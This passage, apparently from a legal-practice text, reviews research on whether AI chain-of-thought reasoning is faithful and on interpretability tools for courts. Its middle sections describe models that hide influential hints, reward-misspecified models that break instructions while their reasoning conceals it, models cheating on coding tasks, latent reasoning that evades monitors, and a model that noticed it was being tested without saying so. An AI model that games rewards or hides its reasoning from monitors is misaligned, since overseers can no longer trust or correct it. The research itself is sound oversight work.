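Researchers run the associate's test on hundreds of questions at a time. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it, and they look for an acknowledgment in the chain of thought. They then calculate:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

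The most influential test is Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. It covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude acknowledged a hint in 25% of the answers the hint influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful ones, so the length of an explanation doesn't assure a lawyer that it is faithful. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised faithfulness modestly and then stopped helping. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

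Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. The hints that added text to the question changed 10,276 answers, and the chains of thought acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful than smaller ones, but the kind of hint made a big difference:

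| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without authorization | 79.4% |

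The partner's opinion in the oven case most resembles the professor's, which went unmentioned in almost half of the answers it changed.

These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The grader also matters. Young's main grader was another language model. A second method combined keyword searches with a panel of three models and gave an average of 82.6% for the same answers. If a vendor advertises that its model's reasoning is 90% faithful, a lawyer should ask which hints were used in the test and who or what graded the results.

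Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers that users see. A keyword search found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress mention of the hint, though a simpler explanation is that a short answer omits most of the reasoning. In either case, a lawyer who reads only the finished memo is less likely to spot an outside influence than one who can also read the chain of thought.

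*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on unaltered standard test questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. The associate would see this if the model answered yes to both "Was the delay material?" and "Was the delay too short to be material?" The paper found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

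### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Some chains of thought deserve more trust than these results suggest. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, distinguishes tasks where a model has to write its reasoning down from tasks where it only tends to.

Nearly all leading language models use a type of network called the Transformer, which produces each fragment of text by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps of a calculation the model can do in sequence before it writes something. To go further, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the bottom layer, much as a person doing long division uses paper. On a hard enough problem, some of the reasoning the model relies on must therefore appear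 in its text. People can usually understand that text because the model first learned language from human writing.

A model can answer the oven question yes or no without writing anything, so its chain of thought may not have affected the answer. If the associate had instead asked for the interest due on forty late payments at changing rates, the model would probably have needed to write out its figures, and she could have checked them line by line. But Korbak and colleagues warn that even on tasks that require written reasoning, the text may contain only part of the relevant reasoning and may omit the part that would cause concern.

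Some researchers recommend reading chains of thought to catch misconduct, using an automated monitor to flag suspicious ones. They call how well this works "monitorability". A chain of thought can be monitorable without being fully faithful, because a monitor only has to notice signs of trouble. For example, models that cheat on a task have sometimes written phrases like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* likewise describes how reading chains of thought may be far more effective than watching only models' actions and outputs. The evidence therefore supports using a chain of thought to look for problems, but it gives much less support to treating one that shows no problems as proof that there are none.

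### Whether a reader can follow the text

A faithful chain of thought is of little use to a reader who cannot follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate how easy the text is to follow (legibility) and how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer it contains (coverage). The chain of thought about the oven would score well on both because it is clear and contains a complete argument, but neither score would show that the partner's opinion had changed the answer.

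Written reasoning can also be illegible without having any other fault. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) note in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that Jose (2025) studied illegible chains of thought by having an AI judge look for meaningless text. They instead tested whether a weaker model can use a stronger model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from twelve open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They cut each chain off at successive points, gave the text up to each point to a much smaller model, and recorded whether it could then solve the problem.

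More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the smaller models, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve but ranked eleventh for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. Length explains some of the difference. The models that wrote briefly ranked in the lower half, apparently because they skipped steps that the smaller models needed. The four most useful models wrote at length and often repeated themselves. A lawyer checking a model's reasoning may have to choose between a short account with gaps and a long one that takes an hour to read.

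The weaker readers in this study were language models, so the results apply to lawyers only by analogy. The usefulness score also helped predict whether a weak model could check mathematical or logical reasoning, but it was less predictive for reasoning that depended on facts, which is common in legal work.

### Which steps made the difference

A lawyer reading a judgment looks for the step that decided the case, since that is what she must attack on appeal. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can find the decisive steps in a chain of thought. They measured the importance of a step by how much it changed the model's chance of ending at the answer it eventually gave:

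importance of a step = chance of that answer after the step − chance of that answer before it

To estimate these chances, the researchers restarted the model fifty times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first passage had no effect, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%, even though the two look equally important on the page.

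Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had shifted the chance by more than ten percentage points. In the mathematics answers of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. They asked other language models to pick out those steps from the text. The best of them did better than random guessing but reached only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

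Training the judges for the task helped mainly when the final answer was wrong. In those cases, 55% to 60% of the steps that the better-trained judges ranked highest were consequential, compared with only 8% to 16% when the answer was right. This suggests that a careful reader may be able to find where an argument went wrong, but is unlikely to find what made a correct one succeed.

A step that this measure rates as unimportant may still be useful. A calculation that the model would write on every run doesn't change the odds, even if the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues also tested small models, mostly on mathematics, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models or legal questions.

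In an experiment closer to the oven case, they gave the model 100 short accounts of personal conflicts in which the online community had strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The model sided with the writer 37% of the time without a hint and 95% of the time with a hint that the writer was not in the wrong. With the hint, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, so the written reasoning usually did not determine the answer.

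People are also bad at telling which steps in a model's written reasoning affected later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people with university degrees the reasoning that two models wrote while solving simple arithmetic problems. In each of 50 questions, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and experience with AI made no difference.

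One example shows why it was so hard for people to pick out the earlier sentence that influenced a later one. In a problem about a man who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence differently. Removing the obvious choice, the earlier sentence that gives the distance, changed nothing, presumably because the distance was still in the problem. The test shows that people can't rely on their ordinary sense of how sentences connect to work out how a model used them. It doesn't show that people misjudge whether an argument is sound, because it measures what the model writes next and not whether it gets the answer right.

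### What further training does to written reasoning

Newer training methods could make these problems worse. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for its final answer, so the chain of thought only has to help produce a good one. Korbak and colleagues point out that this gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable, and that earlier models trained this way have drifted away from clear English. They worry that the drift will grow as developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning.

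Training that rewards or penalizes a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning less truthful. Korbak and colleagues therefore decline to recommend that developers show it to users, since showing it could push companies to make the text look safe to avoid legal and reputational trouble. Courts would presumably add to that pressure if they treated the written reasoning as the model's official reasons.

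Grading chains of thought during training does not always damage them. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally done this with some of its models, investigated, and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment, found the evidence largely reassuring. Its writer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

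A badly designed reward can stop a model's written reasoning from showing how it reached its answer, even when nobody grades the reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained two copies of the same model on the same task, one with a reward that matched the instructions and one with a faulty reward that favored something else. They used three models and three tasks. In one task, the model had to score two texts that human raters had liked equally. The correct reward favored equal scores, while the faulty one favored scoring the text by Google's Gemini above the one by Claude.

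Across the three tasks, the copies with the faulty reward broke their instructions 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the others. A second language model read the task and the chain of thought to check whether the first was pursuing some other goal, and it caught only 18% of the violations. The chains of thought were still mostly about the instructions, even though the answers were aimed at the reward. In a task with a word limit, some answers ran to three times the limit after reasoning that was mainly about staying within it.

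Anyone could have caught those long answers by counting words, but the biased scoring would be harder to spot from a single answer. Similarly, the imagined housing model could write sensibly about tenancy law every time, even though it had learned to favor longer statements.

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They gave another language model examples of answers that had earned high and low rewards, asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favor, and put the best description into the prompt during training. Models trained this way often stated the faulty goal. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

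Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, take a more general approach. They reward a chain of thought for how much it tells a reader about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, each with its own answer. For a one-word answer, the reward is:

reward = log(probability of the answer after its own chain of thought ÷ average probability of that answer after all the chains of thought)

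Suppose the model writes four chains of thought about the oven, and the answer "yes" has a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the first earns log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If "yes" had a probability of 0.9 after all four, each would earn log(0.9/0.9), which is zero. This means a chain of thought that could precede any answer earns nothing. The method also limits how much the model can change which outputs follow from a given text, to discourage it from developing a private code.

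To test this, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains of thought, as developers do to save money. On graduate-level science questions, a combined rating of legibility and coverage fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. The remedy recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, but on competition mathematics it recovered only 24% of the loss. They also applied it to a model whose earlier training had made its reasoning misleading. The share of that model's cheating on programming tasks that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with only slightly more false alarms.

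That is a large improvement, although most of the cheating still went undetected. The method also reveals little when the prompt alone determines the output, because every chain of thought then leads to the same answer. The partner's remark nearly determined the answer to the oven question.

Both remedies depend on developers choosing to use them, and chains of thought seem to be getting harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research that studied this indirectly, by measuring how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what their chains of thought contain. Models that start out better at predicting text, and models with certain design changes, reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control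 over its chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

### Computing without words

Latent reasoning is computation that a model does internally, without writing it out in words. Every language model does some of it, because producing even one word takes a pass through all the model's layers. If models began to do most of their reasoning this way, courts would have a new problem, because there would be less written reasoning to read, whether or not it was faithful.

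Leading models can already do some reasoning that does not appear in their written text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that they can use a stretch of meaningless filler text to do extra computation before they answer, and the filler gives a reader no clue about what they computed. Researchers are also designing systems to reason this way. *INTACT* (2026) describes a small added network that replaces the first written steps with blocks of internal numbers. This made four language models more accurate and shortened their text, but people cannot read the blocks directly as they could the written steps. The models still wrote out the rest of their reasoning.

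The closest thing to a deployed example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would leave less of its thinking visible. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that an anonymous source identified the technique as "recurrent depth". A model with recurrent depth runs information through the same layers more than once before it writes the next word. It can therefore do more steps internally and needs to write down fewer intermediate results.

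OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this. He replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

Astra is nevertheless harder to monitor than OpenAI's earlier models. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence rather than to changes in its architecture. Both could contribute, since OpenAI's November research links each to better reasoning without words. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety overview that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and the company found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

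As of late 2026, at least one deployed model probably uses a design that lets it do more of its reasoning without words. There is no good evidence that any deployed model has stopped needing written reasoning for hard problems.

### What a lawyer can infer from a chain of thought

The associate with the oven question can use the chain of thought as a source of arguments. She can work out from the clause and the cases whether a missed week of trade makes a delay material. If the argument is good, it doesn't matter that the model would not have made it without the partner's remark.

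However, she can't tell the client that the model independently agreed with the partner. The model's answer largely repeated the partner's opinion, so treating it as a second opinion would count the same view twice. She could easily make this mistake because the chain of thought gives a complete legal argument and doesn't mention the partner. She can avoid it by leaving opinions out of her prompt, or by asking the question both with and without them.

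If the chain of thought had mentioned the partner's view, she would have had a good reason to run that comparison, though a mention alone wouldn't prove that the view influenced the answer. She can infer little from the lack of a mention. She also can't safely conclude that the sentence about the missed week determined the answer.

A lawyer should also find out whether she is reading the model's original reasoning or a summary. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because the programming interfaces of these commercial models provide only summaries of the reasoning. A summary is a second account, written afterwards, of reasoning that may already be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. A lawyer who needs the original would have to get it from the vendor, if the vendor kept it.

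More is at stake when the output is a decision. Suppose an arbitrator has the model decide the dispute over the oven, and the supplier suspects that the bakery won because it is a local business. The chain of thought discusses only the delay, so neither side can use it to prove whether location affected the decision. Running the same file many times with only the bakery's address changed would give better evidence, but the supplier's lawyer would need access to the version of the model that made the decision. She could test only for influences she thought of, unless a tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed her to others.

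## Tools that explain a model's decisions from outside or inside

A lawyer who cannot rely on a model's own account of its reasoning can use separate tools to explain the model's decisions. Some work from outside, by changing the model's inputs and recording how the output changes. Others work from inside, by reading the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

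Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME.

SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Suppose that the average defendant in the county with the invented risk score is 33 years old and has one prior arrest. The formula gives that person a score of −1.95. The defendant in the earlier example, aged 28 with two arrests, scored −0.9, and the shares account for the difference:

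−1.95 (average defendant) + 0.8 (second arrest) + 0.25 (five years younger) = −0.9

The shares are less obvious for probabilities, because they depend on the order in which we make the changes. The average defendant has a 12.5% chance of another arrest, and this one has a 28.9% chance. If we add the second arrest first, it raises the chance by 11.6 points, and youth then adds 4.9. If we add youth first, it raises the chance by 3.0 points, and the arrest then adds 13.5. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the arrest gets 12.5 points and youth gets 3.9. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible combinations, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

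LIME makes many altered copies of one case, such as the same defendant at 27 or with three arrests, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. For a large network, the formula holds only for defendants similar to this one. The expert chooses how strongly to favor the closest copies, and a different choice can give a different formula.

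Either method could help a defense lawyer decide which records to check first. If she learns that the second arrest accounts for most of her client's extra risk, she will start with the record of that arrest.

But the shares also depend on the comparison group, which is not part of the model. Suppose an expert compares the defendant with people charged with burglary, who in this county average two arrests and an age of 23. Their score is −0.65. The defendant's number of arrests matches their average, so his second arrest now contributes nothing, while his age lowers his score by 0.25. Being 28 counted against him in the first explanation but now counts in his favor, though neither the formula nor the defendant has changed.

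### Attributions that disagree or mislead

An attribution can also change because the vendor picked a different model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that classifiers with similar accuracy on the same data can rank the inputs very differently. Two models can be equally accurate for different reasons, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the attribution method. But a vendor with several equally accurate models could sell the one whose explanations look most respectable.

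Some failures lie in the methods themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects studies of attribution. Many of them examine image networks, where the explanation is a map of the parts of a picture that mattered to the output. Researchers have altered inputs so that the map changed completely while the output stayed the same. Others replaced a network's trained parameters with random numbers and still got plausible maps. Researchers have also proved mathematically that no attribution method can meet certain intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

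A dishonest vendor could hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP. These tools typically query a model with made-up combinations of inputs, some of them unlike any real person, such as an 18-year-old with thirty arrests. The vendor's software could detect such combinations and score them by a harmless rule while scoring real defendants by a discriminatory one, much as Volkswagen's cars ran differently during emissions tests.

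The dead salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The standard analysis of the time ran so many statistical tests that some succeeded by chance. The paper runs a similar test on a language model with random parameters, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier could still use the model's internal numbers to predict, to some extent, whether sentences from film reviews were positive.

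A court could ask for the control the paper recommends, which is to run the same explanation method on a scrambled copy of the network. If the scrambled copy produces an equally convincing explanation, the original explanation is poor evidence of what the network learned. This control won't help with what the paper considers the deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations can fit the same behavior equally well.

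### Changing one fact at a time

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have altered the result. It is a more limited claim than an attribution and is easier to check. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professor Ashley Deeks gives the example of a person whom an algorithm rates as likely to reoffend. She suggests testing whether the rating would differ if the person were ten years older or had one fewer arrest.

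Suppose the county labels anyone above 25% "high risk". If the defense lawyer enters one arrest instead of two, the chance falls from 28.9% to 15.4% and the label disappears. If the second arrest belongs to another man, the judge needs to know that the label depends on it. The lawyer could run the same test on a large network without understanding anything inside it.

The label would also disappear if the defendant were 32, because his chance would then be just under 25%. Both counterfactuals are true, but he can contest an arrest and not his age. Deeks points out that a counterfactual explanation can offer one or several alternatives and change one or many factors. A court that lets the vendor choose the explanation may get the one least useful to the defendant.

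Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, also describe "semi-factual" explanations, which identify facts that made no difference. These could wrongly suggest that a model does not discriminate. If a network can infer a defendant's race from either his neighborhood or his school, changing only one of them may leave the score the same. The lawyer has to suspect both and change them together to find the effect.

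Another outside method is to train a simple surrogate model to imitate the opaque one. Deeks describes a decision tree that closely matched an opaque model of diabetes risk, which let researchers see how the model weighed factors such as cholesterol and nicotine dependence. A surrogate for a sentencing algorithm might show how the algorithm works without exposing the vendor's trade secrets. But if the surrogate matches the original in 95% of cases, one defendant in twenty gets an explanation of a result the original didn't produce. Even when the two models produce the same result, they may reach it in different ways.

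### Explanations in the form of legal arguments

Prajescu and Confalonieri think explanations for law should look like legal arguments. They start from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, in which an argument has a claim, facts that support it, a rule linking the facts to the claim, backing for the rule, exceptions, and a degree of confidence. For the risk score, the claim would be that the defendant is high risk, the facts would be his age and two arrests, and the rule would be that people with such records are often arrested again. A mistaken arrest would be an exception, so the defense lawyer could easily see where to respond.

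They then map how arguments attack one another. In one example, a car hits a pedestrian who crossed on a red light. The driver argues that the pedestrian ignored the light and ran out unpredictably. The pedestrian's side replies that she is a child who does not understand traffic rules, and that the driver was speeding and had time to stop. The driver says he reacted as well as he could, and the pedestrian's side says he was distracted.

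Prajescu and Confalonieri award the case to the pedestrian because her side has the larger set of compatible arguments. This misapplies the rule they use, which comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. The rule selects sets of arguments that can answer every attack and cannot be enlarged, however many arguments they contain. This map has two such sets. In one, the driver was distracted and is at fault. In the other, the driver reacted as well as possible, and neither side's main claim survives. The map can't decide the case, but it shows a judge that the outcome depends on whether the driver was distracted.

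Another version of the method attaches a value to each argument and lets the court rank the values. If a customer says his account was hacked and seeks a refund from his bank, the same map favors the customer when customer protection ranks first and the bank when fairness does. A judge who disagrees with the result can see which value judgment produced it.

An argument of this kind shows how a system reached its answer only if the system used the argument to decide. A program that decides cases by working through the map therefore explains its decisions faithfully, but someone has to supply the arguments and the attacks between them, and Prajescu and Confalonieri wrote theirs by hand. If a neural network decides and a program composes the argument afterwards, the argument only justifies the answer. For example, a model could set out the bakery's case for canceling the oven in perfect Toulmin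 form without mentioning the partner's opinion.

Prajescu and Confalonieri say that argumentation forces a model to reason in a structured way. For a neural network, argumentation guarantees only that the text is structured, and tests of chains of thought have found that such text can omit the factor that changed the answer. They do not explain the output of any trained model or try the method on judges, and they list tests in judicial settings as future work. They also claim that example-based and rule-based explanations cannot be challenged. This seems wrong, because a lawyer can challenge a counterfactual by disputing an arrest it mentions.

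These explanations are best suited to cases where a court wants to judge reasons on their merits, as Volokh proposed for machine-written opinions. They would not help the oven supplier find out whether the bakery won because it was local.

### Finding features inside a network

Interpretability research could in principle answer the supplier's question. When a network processes a text, each of its units computes a number called an activation. Researchers look for patterns in these activations that stand for something people can name, such as a city or a tone of voice.

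One method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a piece of information from a network's activations. A probe might show that the network encodes a defendant's race. That would not prove that race affected the score, because a network can hold information that it doesn't use for a particular output.

Individual neurons are often hard to label. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, an idea called superposition. They therefore train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few components, called features, from a very large set. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more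 likely, then suppress it to see whether the output changes.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows why the last step matters. Researchers asked a model what color grass is and found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned the numerical codes programmers use for colors. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the model gave the code for blue.

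Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw which words and later features each one promoted. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample. Still, they suggest that when an expert testifies that a network's "race feature" was active, the cross-examining lawyer should ask whether anyone suppressed the feature and how that affected the network's score.

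Even disabling part of a network to see whether it affects the output can mislead researchers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks in which other parts compensate, so the output stays the same although the disabled part had been contributing. It also reports that sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in networks with random parameters. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that in many settings where researchers thought these features helped them detect information, stronger simple methods did as well or better.

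Connections between features can also be misleading. A network has to route many features through a limited number of channels, so some features end up connected for no useful reason. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that two features can be strongly connected even if they never occur together in practice. If an expert found such a connection between "lives in the north of the county" and "will reoffend", it might never have affected a defendant.

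Cammarata is more optimistic about reading neurons directly. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron responses had one main job, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job. If they hold up, experts will argue less about what the parts of a network mean and more about how thousands of them combined to produce one output.

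### Translating internal activity into text

The newest tools describe a network's internal state in sentences instead of cataloging its parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

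For the oven question, the tool might produce a description such as "a senior colleague expects the answer yes". If the activations contained that information, leaving it out of the description would probably make the reconstruction worse. A lawyer who read the description would learn about an influence that the chain of thought omitted, without having to guess it beforehand.

The method rewards descriptions only for helping the second copy reconstruct the numbers, not for being true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they reflected a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they also revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but had not written this in its output. The researchers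 checked these findings with other methods, and a court should expect the same of any expert who offers such a description as evidence.

A related tool, the J-lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. It measures how small changes in a layer's numbers affect later ones and averages the results over many pieces of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October edition of *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. One improvement is a filter that removes spurious words from the results. In litigation, the opposing party would want to see what the filter removed.

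Tools that read a model's internal activity matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in its chain of thought. Concern about this ability was one reason the Anthropic team shifted toward safety work, and it adds urgency to the team's work on monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

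Lindsey's team also investigates incidents, such as cases where models attacked real computer systems. These investigations often depend on what was going on inside the model when it acted and which details of the situation influenced it. A court would ask much the same questions after an AI system had caused harm. But Anthropic was investigating its own models with its own tools, and a claimant's expert would need access to both.

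Interpretability may be more useful to courts for answering questions about a model as a whole than for explaining single decisions. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into models. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A court that had ordered a company to delete someone's data from a model might want a similar test before accepting that the company had complied.

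### Letting judges decide what counts as an explanation

Deeks proposes that judges decide case by case which of the many imperfect methods gives a good enough explanation for each purpose, as common law courts have developed other rules. They would look for explanations that help expose errors and bias and that suit the people who need them.

A court reviewing a regulation might ask what data an agency's model learned from and how often it errs. If the agency used a model to refuse someone a pilot's license, the court might want that particular refusal explained. At sentencing, the judge might prefer a general account of the algorithm, while the defendant would need to know which facts about him raised the score. Deeks expects developers to respond by building the explanations that courts ask for. A statute would be more predictable at first, but judges can adapt more easily as the technology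 changes, and they have the facts of a real dispute before them.

The proposal works well for systems that someone can explain. A judge who orders the county to let defendants rerun the risk score with corrected facts will get something useful with little effort. If a judge orders an explanation of a large network's decision, someone will produce one, but it may be false. If judges accept whatever sounds clear, developers will have much more reason to make explanations clear than accurate. Courts would also have to demand evidence that an explanation is accurate.

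People also have to understand the explanation, and one that only specialists can follow may simply replace the problem of understanding the model with the problem of choosing between experts. The prosecution's expert could compare the defendant with the county average and testify that his age raised his score. The defense's expert could compare him with other people charged with burglary and testify that his age lowered it. Both experts' arithmetic would be correct, but a defendant who could not afford an expert would hear only the prosecution's version.

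Deeks anticipates part of this objection by asking judges to consider who will use an explanation and how long it should take to understand. Deeks also suggests that courts have been slow to demand explanations partly because they lack confidence in their ability to use them. Judges already manage disputes between experts in areas such as medicine and engineering. Disputes over how to explain a network are harder because incompatible explanations can fit its behavior equally well, so experts can disagree without either being mistaken.

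A judge could make such a dispute easier to settle by having the experts test their explanations. The experts would agree on a comparison group before either ran any software. Each would then use their explanation to predict how the score would change for perhaps twenty altered versions of the defendant's data, and the vendor would run those versions through the model in front of both sides. The judge could count how many predictions were correct without knowing how either expert had made them.

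## Experiments on people who check AI outputs

Lawyers, clerks and judges usually have to decide whether to accept a model's draft, recommendation or score without seeing two experts test their explanations against the model. Several research teams have run experiments on how well people judge such outputs.

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need outputs that they know to be wrong and a comparison group that does the same work without the system. Suppose a clerk reviews 100 files with a tool that gives the wrong answer on ten of them. She accepts six of the wrong answers and decides the other four files correctly, while a clerk without the tool would have decided eight of the ten correctly. If the tool also raises her score on the other 90 files from 75 to 85, she makes six more correct decisions overall. A trial that reported only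 her overall accuracy would show this gain but not the four extra mistakes on the files where the tool was wrong.

### Law students drafting with AI

Most trials on legal tasks use law students and grade the work they hand in. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave students realistic assignments to complete with or without GPT-4. The model made them much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

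Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools. One was o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The other was Vincent AI, a legal research product that retrieves legal sources first and then writes its answer from them. The 127 students each did six assignments, such as an email to a client or an analysis of a complaint. As Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, explains, each student did two of them without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the main figures:

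| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of the six assignments | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of the six assignments | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Fabrications in the finished work | 11 | 3 |

Much of the gain in quality came from clearer, better organized and more professional writing. With o1-preview, the legal analysis also improved on three assignments. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, though o1-preview did improve accuracy when students had to analyze a single document they were given. A partner who judges a memo partly by its polish may find AI-assisted work harder to assess, because polish improves more reliably than accuracy.

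The table counts only the fabrications that students left in their work. Each student did two assignments, giving about 254 pieces of work for each tool, so o1-preview averaged one surviving fabrication for every 23 pieces. These totals are a poor measure of how well the students checked, because they leave out the fabrications students caught. Students using o1-preview caught almost none if it invented twelve things, but nearly all if it invented two hundred. According to Needham, students working without AI had about as many fabrications in total as those using Vincent.

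Another trial gives some evidence that students accept changes they should reject. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes how about 100 upper-level students synthesized legal materials, applied them to a client's problem and then revised the resulting memo. Those who used AI for the synthesis did it 50% to 70% better than the others. They also wrote better analyses in the next stage, when nobody could use AI. This is encouraging, though they may have done better simply because they started from better notes.

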